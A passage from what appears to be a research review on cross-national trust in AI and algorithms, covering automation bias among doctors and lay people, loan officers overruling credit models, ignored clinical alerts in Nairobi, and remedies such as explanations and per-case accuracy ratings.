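National differences were small in the 20-country study of trust in algorithms. Participants in Japan, Britain and the United States trusted algorithms less than those in Armenia, the reference country, but only by 0.12 to 0.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The other 16 countries did not differ significantly from Armenia. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for 16% of the variation in answers that the model's other factors left unexplained, and differences between the scenarios for 2%. Most of the rest came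 from people answering differently from one scenario to the next. However, the participants were young people recruited on social media, who probably resemble each other more across countries than whole populations do.

The Melbourne survey had broader samples and found larger gaps between countries. Kiss and Rosa-García's results imply that national averages for acceptance have a standard deviation of 0.34 points on the survey's five-point scale. Differences between countries must account for 5–19% of the variation in individual answers, a range rather than an exact share because the published figures group some of the five answers together. The other 81–95% is variation among people in the same country, though some of it is noise.

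Knowing people's countries can still help predict who is more accepting when those countries are at opposite extremes. If answers within each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, a randomly chosen Indian would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Australian about 82% of the time. For Argentina and the United States, whose averages are half a point apart, the Argentine would be more accepting about 64% of the time.

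## Do people who defer to AI follow it when it is wrong, and who is harmed?

People do follow AI advice when it is wrong, including experienced doctors, though they do so less often than beginners. It is much less certain that people who say they accept AI follow its mistakes more than sceptics do, or that Indians do so more than Finns. These two claims are the least supported part of the argument that accepting populations are at greater risk. Hardly any researchers have given people in several countries the same task with the same wrong advice.

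### Doctors

Automation bias, first described in aviation, means following a machine's wrong output when one's own knowledge or other evidence should have corrected it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

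Newer trials use language models. In Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

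| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, the group given flawed advice got the first-choice diagnosis right about 29 percentage points less often in those cases. Some of that gap may not be automation bias. The trial compared good advice with bad and had no group working without AI, so even a doctor who spotted every planted error would have lacked the help the other group received. The training didn't make the doctors immune, though it may have made them more careful.

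Doctors can tell good advice from bad to some extent. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched 64% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and gave up a right answer 35% of the time when the AI was wrong.

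The cited sources seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians who had the right answer but thought a source supported the AI's wrong one gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to believe the AI may be more likely to see support in its sources. Even so, a careful doctor ought to check sources, and here doing so sometimes made matters worse. Other kinds of explanation may not help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

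Judging by the published counts, the AI in Chanda's study was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have done even better by always following it. They followed it when it was wrong in 17 decisions, or 23 per 1,000.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI that helps pathologists diagnose lung disease. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and 12 readings, or about 2 per 1,000, met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error. Much of the difference between this rate and Chanda's is due to the AI's error rate, which was 2.3% in the pathology trial and 12.5% in Chanda's.

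Experiments that plant errors in a third or half of the cases therefore show how doctors react to a mistake, but the mistakes are more frequent than in practice. But doctors may check a system less carefully when it is almost always right, which would make each of its rare errors more dangerous.

Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about rare mistakes, because adopting one wrong diagnosis in a hundred would barely change a doctor's notes overall.

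### Patients and other lay people

Lay people have less knowledge to help them catch a mistake. Orson Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnose skin diseases with the help of AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when a language model explained the AI's diagnosis in plain words, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% if the diagnosis was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, lay people gain on balance only when the AI is right in more than about 62% of cases (21 / (13 + 21)).

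Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but their task was different from the one given to lay people. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder job of working out which diseases a patient might have. The difference between the two groups may therefore be partly due to the tasks. Medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians, and they deferred to wrong advice noticeably more often.

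The people who deferred most were those who did worst without the AI. Deferring may be sensible for them on average, since the AI is probably better than they are, but it leaves them with no protection when the AI is wrong.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is weaker evidence than its title suggests. In it, lay people rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. The researchers collected 150 patients' questions that doctors had answered on an online medical service, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians sorted the AI's answers into more and less accurate ones. In one experiment, 96 people rated a selection of the answers without knowing who had written them.

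| Lay people's rating | Doctors' answers | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The differences in the last row are not statistically significant, so people were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of answer. This is worrying, but it isn't deference to AI, because the participants didn't know an AI had written any of the answers. They found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', and may simply have liked the clearer prose.

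An answer counted as "less accurate" if most of the physicians rated its accuracy "maybe" or worse, so not all of these answers were wrong. Physicians also seem to have rated the AI's answers lower because they came from an AI. Those who knew the source rated them less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know found no significant difference. Lay people who thought the AI about as good as the doctors may therefore have been partly right. GPT-3 is several generations old, so its share of poor answers (44%) is no guide to current chatbots.

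A study in India suggests that people follow wrong advice most readily when it matches what they expect from a doctor. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed conversations with two chatbots to 100 adults on a Bangalore campus. Both chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis, but the first recommended the treatment in the medical guidelines, while the second recommended what local doctors often prescribe: antibiotics for a cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for an 18-month-old child, and an injection for a tension headache. Most participants preferred the second chatbot.

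These people seem to have judged both chatbots against their experience of doctors rather than deferred to AI as such, since they favoured one chatbot over the other. That experience can mislead. Raghunath and colleagues cite research in which 61% of Indian outpatients received an injection although only 5–10% needed one. Where bad practice is this common, a chatbot that repeats it could do more harm than one that makes a strange mistake, because users would be more likely to question the strange mistake.

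### Do people with a favourable attitude follow more wrong advice?

To answer this, researchers need to measure people's attitudes to AI first and then give them advice that is sometimes wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then usually received a suggestion, which was randomly right or wrong and was described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

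Horowitz and Kahn report that people who trusted AI more were more likely to change their answers after its advice, though the relationship was not linear. But in the regressions that adjust for people's background in AI, the coefficient for attitude is negative, which would mean that people who liked AI changed their answers less, unless the scale runs from favourable to unfavourable. The main analysis also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Some changes may have corrected mistakes, so a higher rate of switching is not in itself automation bias.

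The results for knowledge are clearer. People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. As with trust, though, these figures include switches to right answers.

### The same test in different populations

The aircraft experiment comes closest to comparing how often people follow wrong advice in populations that accept AI more and those that accept it less. It included people in China, where acceptance of AI is high, and in Japan and Australia, where it is low. However, Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for differences between countries and did not report how often people in each country followed wrong advice. Researchers could presumably use the data to find out with little extra work, at least for these nine countries. None of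 the nine is poor, and the samples in China and Russia were urban.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) compared how much people relied on AI in different languages. For each of three languages, they recruited 45 people who spoke both that language and English, and gave them hard geography questions in both. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The researchers then multiplied how often people relied on confidently worded replies by how often such replies from GPT-4o were wrong in a separate test.

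| Language | People relied on a confident reply | Confident replies that were wrong | Estimated risk of relying on a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The risk of over-reliance is highest in Japanese, although Japan is among the countries least accepting of AI. If survey answers predicted over-reliance, we would expect the opposite. But the risks in the last column are calculated, and participants never saw the answers, so nobody in the experiment followed a wrong one. The comparison with English is also between the same people in two languages, so it shows the effect of wording more than of national attitudes. A polite "I think" is so common in Japanese that readers may not take it as a warning.

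Other comparisons have different limitations. In the simulated drone missions, Indian participants followed the AI about as often as participants from OECD countries, but none of the options was clearly wrong. Chanda's 46 physicians came from 21 countries, or about two per country, which is too few to compare countries. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public. It finds the military group less prone to automation bias and links the difference to training. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a paper on automated spacecraft, describes research on culture and trust in automation as very limited. Its one example is a finding that Mexicans trust automated decision aids more than Americans do, which doesn't show that they rely on them more.

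Comparing results across separate studies doesn't help much. For example, the figures for Indian health workers measure what they said they would do in medical decisions, while those for people judging used-car prices measure what they did in a task with little at stake.

### How accepted errors could go unnoticed

Someone who follows wrong advice may be harmed once, but the harm grows if nobody notices the mistake and the system keeps making it. Researchers have documented some parts of this process, but other parts are only plausible inferences.

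Deference becomes harmful when people who receive a wrong decision do not complain. The best evidence comes from lending, where borrowers defer by leaving a wrong refusal or an unfair charge unchallenged. To hold a lender to account, somebody must demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences if it isn't good enough. Ramesh and colleagues argue that Indian borrowers who blamed themselves for bad experiences released the loan platforms from this accountability. Their interviews document the self-blame, but not how many justified complaints it prevented. Borrowers may also stay silent out of fear, since some lending apps threaten and shame their customers. In medicine, the evidence of self-blame comes mainly from people discussing hypothetical systems, so the claim that it stops patients from complaining is more speculative.

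Without complaints, a lender has little chance of discovering its wrong refusals. Suppose one lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a country where 10% of them complain, and another wrongly refuses 2,000 in a country where 2% complain. The first receives 100 complaints and the second 40, so the second lender's system seems more accurate even though it made twice as many wrong refusals. These numbers are invented, and no published case shows that a lender missed a fault in this way. Such a case would be hard to document because missing complaints leave no record.

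Developers may then take their users' trust as proof that the system works. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have also mainly measured trust. Even a rise in accuracy can mislead, as it could in the used-car experiment. Lay people in Xu's experiment also judged moles more accurately largely because they deferred to a good model. But it is still an inference that any hospital or lender has kept a faulty system because its users liked it.

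A system that seems successful is likely to spread to people it has not been properly tested on, and there is good evidence that it can be less accurate for them. In Rathi's tests, 18% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong in Mandarin, compared with 11% in English. In skin diagnosis, Zewe reports that a model designed to counter bias against darker skin reduced the differences in accuracy between skin tones, which implies that diagnosis had been less accurate for some of them. South First, an Indian news site, says India accounts for 16.5% of ChatGPT's global traffic, just behind the United States, and describes heavy use for health questions where healthcare is limited. But chatbots would probably have spread in India even if people there trusted them less, because they are cheap and always available.

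Finally, one model can repeat its error for everyone it assesses. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 20% of the borrowers who would repay. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, a reliable borrower who applies to all three has a 0.8% chance of three refusals. If all three use the same model and data, the chance is 20%. For real lenders, the chance is in between, because separate models often draw on similar records.

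Algorithms have also repeated errors in practice, including one that overlooked Black patients in American hospitals and one behind the false fraud accusations in the Netherlands. In lending, the Kenyan start-up's rule could count against anyone who shared a phone.

The American and Dutch cases also give reason to doubt that the populations most accepting of AI are in the most danger. Americans are among the people least accepting of AI, yet the American patients were still harmed. The algorithms could harm these patients and the Dutch families without their trust, because hospital staff and officials acted on the output.

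## What is lost when people reject sound automated decisions?

The losses from rejecting sound automated advice are best measured for doctors, who often do worse than the AI even when they can see its advice. Loan officers have a more mixed record, and sometimes make better decisions than the formula they overrule. It is harder to say how much patients and borrowers lose by avoiding automated decisions, or how often they are right to avoid them.

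### Doctors who discount good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the chance of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, the AI gave the higher estimate to the right patient 85% of the time, outperforming 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's and radiologists' estimates would have reached 88%. Yet seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

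They had not ignored the AI, since its estimates brought theirs about 18% closer to it. Agarwal and colleagues describe what they did with a formula:

new log-odds = d × own log-odds + b × AI's evidence.

The odds are the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output is in a patient with the disease than in one without it. The weight on the radiologist's own estimate is d, and the weight on the AI's evidence is b. Someone who gave both their full weight would have b and d equal to 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, d was 0.88 and b only 0.26. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is nine times more likely if the patient has the disease. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should raise her estimate to 69%. With the estimated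 weights, she would raise it to about 34%.

Some of this caution is reasonable, because the AI and the radiologist are looking at the same X-ray and their evidence overlaps. But the radiologists don't seem to have allowed for the overlap. An uncertain estimate from the AI may only repeat what a radiologist has already seen, and she then counts the same evidence twice. The AI improved accuracy when it was confident that a disease was absent and reduced accuracy when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct their excess caution but not their double counting.

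Rejecting good advice can lead to more wrong answers than accepting bad advice, even when doctors do both at about the same rate. This happened with the dermatology physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested. Because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, they missed 61 chances to correct a mistake by rejecting good advice and gave up 17 right answers by accepting bad advice.

In a dermatology task described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), doctors who were initially wrong adopted the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time on average. When their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time. In a second task, in which non-experts judged art, the people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. Some people who seem to judge bad advice well may therefore just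 be in the habit of ignoring advice.

### When the AI does better alone

Several trials have found that a language model working alone outscores doctors who can consult it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that in another trial, on treatment decisions, the model helped physicians, but they did no better than the model alone.

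A gap of this kind does not prove that doctors rejected good advice, because they may never have asked for it. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American generalists to write plans for the kinds of cases that family doctors refer to specialists, and examined the messages between the doctors and the AI. Doctors with AI did better than those without, but some hardly used it, and those who used it exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages per case on average. They left many of the AI's appropriate recommendations out of their plans and scored below the leading AI systems alone. If they had added everything the AI suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and the AI's.

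However, the scoring was strict about omissions. A doctor lost marks for not writing down that the patient should come back in two weeks, even if she would have said so in the consultation. The size of the loss from rejecting sound automated decisions is therefore uncertain.

The loss is not inevitable. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians used a system that showed where their own diagnosis and the AI's agreed and differed. They reached 82–85% accuracy, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone reached 90%, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the remaining gap.

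### Ignored alerts in Nairobi

Studies using written cases show how doctors weigh advice, but no patient is harmed if they weigh it badly. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult with real patients. It checks the notes of clinical officers, who complete three years of study and an internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. A green light means no concern, and a yellow light means moderate concern. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can disagree.

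In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At first, 35–40% of their visits still ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as among officers who could not see the alerts. The share fell to 20% after Penda improved the tool and encouraged officers to use it. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, but independent physicians rated the visits.

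The table shows how often those physicians found a significant error, depending on the last alert for that part of the visit. It includes alerts that the software would have given officers who did not have the tool.

| Part of the visit | Ended in red | Ended in yellow | Ended in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choosing tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
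| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

An officer who left a treatment alert unresolved was usually making a mistake. Leaving a diagnosis alert unresolved was a mistake closer to half the time. For the choice of tests, the colour of the alert carried no information, so an officer who ignored those alerts probably lost nothing.

It is less clear how much ignoring the alerts harmed patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial of the tool with 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of these, the officer must have followed the advice at least partly,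 so partial compliance accounted for more of the unjustified responses than outright refusal did.

Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement. Officers rejected a great deal of good advice, but the trial did not show that patients were worse off for it, at least within two weeks.

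### Loan officers who overrule the formula

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised comparison in which car loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had 6.8% lower default rates. An earlier version (Jansen and colleagues, 2020) gives the sample as 140,000 applications. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones. Because they worked in place of the algorithm rather than correcting it, the result doesn't show how much is lost when people override its decisions.

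In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 small-business loans from a Chinese lender. An AI recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then talked to the applicant for about half an hour and made the final decision. The officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the AI's terms. Officers added the most value when they used information the AI lacked, such as whether the applicant's family would help out.

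The average includes many bad overrides, since officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. They added less value when they were probably tired and when they asked for data that the AI had already processed, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of algorithm aversion. This sign is indirect, because an officer may have a good reason to ask for the same figures again. The AI's profits are also hypothetical and depend on the assumption that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on its terms.

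Profit measures the outcome for the lender, and an override that lowers it may still help the borrower. The officers charged 14.5% interest on average where the AI had recommended 18.2%, and lent about a quarter more. The lower rate may have left borrowers better off, unless the larger loan was more than they could repay.

Other evidence favours some discretion. Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta in which lenders with more freedom to depart from a machine-generated credit score reduced their credit risk more. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes an experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. But discretion can also lead to favouritism. Some Kenyan borrowers blacklisted by credit bureaus get loans through church or community cooperatives because they know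 the directors or loan officers. One person interviewed by Mwesigwa and colleagues blamed this practice for many of the country's bad loans.

Whether an override approves or refuses a loan matters most to applicants. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender that passes cases to a person when its model is unsure. If the model leans towards refusal because it has little data on people like the applicant, an officer who knows her circumstances can approve a good loan that the model would have refused. But if the officer refuses when the model leans towards approval, she is worse off than if the model had decided alone. Where officers are prejudiced, such refusals mainly affect the groups that human review should protect.

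### Patients and borrowers who stay away

How much a patient loses by refusing an AI diagnosis depends on whether she can get a diagnosis another way. Nearly half of the Americans who heard that an AI clinic was more accurate than a specialist chose the specialist. They would still have seen a doctor, so their loss is the difference in accuracy. If a patient's clinic has a camera and software but there is no eye doctor within reach, refusing the AI may mean she isn't screened at all.

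The effect on health gaps depends on what care people had before. In an invented example, two groups of 10,000 people have had no eye screening, and 100 people in each group have a treatable disease. A new AI test detects 90% of cases. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second take the test, it finds 72 cases in the first and 54 in the second. Both groups gain, but a gap of 18 cases opens between them. If the disease is twice as common in the second, warier group, the programme misses 92 cases there and 28 in the first. A modest difference in uptake can therefore matter a great deal when the people who decline the test are also more likely to be ill.

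Studies of attitudes don't measure how much is lost when people refuse. In one study reviewed by Shi and colleagues, researchers interviewed 20 Latino patients with diabetes in the United States about AI that reads images of the eye. Interviews like these can reveal why someone might refuse, but not how many people miss the test as a result. People may also accept AI more readily in practice than their opinions suggest. In the Kenyan trial, only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined to take part, and patients whose officers had the AI were as satisfied as the others. Agreeing to join a study isn't the same as accepting an AI's diagnosis, and these people had already come to the clinic. Still, clinicians in the trial left far more good advice unused than patients did.

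Borrowers can also lose by avoiding automated lenders. The Black-owned American firms whose applications went to conventional lenders lost out, for example. But nobody knows how many applicants choose a bank because they distrust software and how many choose it because it is nearby.

### When refusal is sound

A person who refuses an accurate system may have a good reason. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) separates two motives for refusal, a belief that algorithms do worse work and a dislike of using them. In Antoniou's model, people approve work if the quality they expect is at least as great as their distaste for its source. Clear information about quality should remove reluctance based on that belief, but not reluctance based on dislike. Antoniou's experiment found no aversion of either kind, though its participants were only checking answers to economics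 questions.

Telling warranted refusal from aversion requires knowing how accurate both the AI and the alternative are for the group concerned. Suppose an AI is right for 92% of all patients but only 80% of those with dark skin, while the available doctor is right for 85% of patients whatever their skin colour. A dark-skinned patient who hears the 92% figure and still chooses the doctor has made the better choice, whether she knew the other figures or guessed, even though she seems to dislike machines. A light-skinned patient who does the same has made the worse choice.

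The accuracy figure for the group must also be based on enough cases. If developers tested the AI on 50 people from a minority and it was right for 45 of them, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. With 1,000 people and the same 90% success rate, the range narrows to 88–92%. Someone whose group appears only a few dozen times in the test data may therefore be right to remain doubtful even when the published figure looks excellent.

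An applicant also needs to know who produced the figure. Mwesigwa and colleagues found that when credit models in Kenya did worse than claimed, lenders' staff justified the shortfall, blamed someone or overrode the model at their own discretion. An applicant has little reason to trust such a lender's claims.

Rejecting a single piece of advice can also be reasonable, even when the advice is correct. When physicians in Chanda's study saw no support for the AI's answer in its cited sources, they rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 cases. This was probably still a sensible policy, because the AI was right on only 66% of the questions for which most of the physicians who rated its sources found no support, compared with 93% of the others.

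Finally, refusal can force developers to improve a system. Officers at Penda used the first version of AI Consult, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background, then adjusted its alerts because officers began to ignore it when it interrupted too often. Refusal led to these changes because Penda recorded what its officers did with the advice. A patient who stays away from a screening van without telling anyone puts no such pressure on the developer. She also misses the screening, while any improvement to the system benefits later patients.

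### Which harm people notice

When people reject sound automated decisions, it is rarely possible to name those who would have benefited. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult could prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, or one in 14, but nobody can identify which visits those are. By contrast, the Dutch families whom officials wrongly accused of fraud with an algorithm's help could be counted and named.

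When someone follows sound automated advice, the result occasionally shows what would have been lost by rejecting it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits an AI tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. If she had dismissed the alert, his parents would have had no reason to connect a later illness with that decision.

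Lenders see the two mistakes just as unequally. Tasche (2012) points out in *Bounds for rating override rates* that when an officer overrules a model to approve a loan and the borrower defaults, the override looks like a clear mistake. It may not have been one, since some borrowers with a true default risk of just 5% will still default. An officer who overrules the model to refuse a loan doesn't risk looking wrong in this way. The Chinese lender cannot even review its refusals, because privacy law forbids it to keep data on rejected applicants. Officers who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to refuse.

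Harm is hard to see when it comes from a loan, referral or treatment that was never given. An algorithm's wrong refusals are just as hard to see, so the difference in visibility does not always favour caution about AI. Wu and colleagues measured this kind of harm by including an imaginary doctor who does nothing. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 3–25% for the AI systems. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were also omissions.

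## What brings acceptance into line with how good the system is?

A remedy for misplaced trust in AI should make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Many remedies only make people follow more or less advice, whether it is right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which the tested conditions made reliance more appropriate, five in which they made it less appropriate, and six with no clear effect. Second opinions and designs that make people think for themselves tended to help, while the usual kinds of explanation and displays of the AI's uncertainty did not.

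### Accuracy figures and warnings

An overall accuracy figure can help people decide whether to use a system, but not which of its answers to reject. A stated limit is more useful if people can tell whether it applies to them. A warning that a skin app is less accurate on dark skin gives patients with dark skin a reason to see a doctor, without discouraging other patients from using the app.

A rating for each case can help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosis assessed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors planted by the researchers. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light, based on the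 average of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The gain probably reflects better judgement and not just more caution, because when half the advice is wrong, following less of it indiscriminately loses at least as many right answers as it adds. But the doctors saw the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so the trial can't show which helped.

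Even a good warning that an AI may be wrong does little for someone who has no other way to judge the case. Suppose an AI is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a traffic light shows users when to trust it. The light is green for 750 cases, and the AI gets 690 of them right. It is red for the other 250, and the AI gets 110 of them right. A patient who follows the AI on green and does the opposite on red gets 830 right answers, only 30 more than by always following it. A doctor who follows the AI on green but studies the red cases herself, and gets 200 of them right, reaches 890.

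The trial took place in Lahore, Pakistan, and was open only to doctors with at least ten hours of training in language models, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. It is one of the few tests of a remedy outside rich countries, but doctors with that training may think about AI quite differently from their patients.

### Explanations

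An explanation can help people check advice or just make it more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each from a short description and scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's in cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong.

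| What the radiologists saw | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 87.7% | 80.0% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% | +12.2 points |

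The list of five possible diagnoses did worst. This is surprising because doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes. In the table, radiologists followed wrong advice less often with this reasoning than with the list, but just as often as with the bare diagnosis. Some of the gain came from the AI being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it didn't (75%). An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was not significant in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. The figures for wrong advice also rest on fewer than seven cases in each format.

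The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose one by asking its staff could easily have picked the list.

In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected hardly changed, from 40.0% to 37.7%. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating this as better judgement, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. Cited sources had a stronger effect. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when the AI was right and doctors had begun with a wrong answer, 77% switched if they thought a source supported the AI, compared with 34% if they saw no support. Apparent support also led doctors to abandon right answers.

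Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely on AI more appropriately when they can verify its claims themselves. If so, lenders should give reasons that applicants can check. An applicant can tell whether the lender has her income right, but not whether 0.3 is the right weight to give her phone bills.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs make people commit to an answer before the AI shows its own, which is one form of cognitive forcing. They will then notice when the AI contradicts them, but if they saw its advice first, they might never form a view of their own. According to Mishra and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

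Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also give people an answer to defend. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, participants all predicted reoffending first, and switched only a third of the time when a single AI adviser disagreed. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions made doctors more accurate if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. But *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

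Deciding before seeing the AI's advice seems best suited to people who would otherwise accept too much of it, and it could make things worse for doctors who already discount good advice. It also requires enough knowledge to form an opinion. A radiologist can commit to her own diagnosis first, but most patients would only be guessing.

### Training

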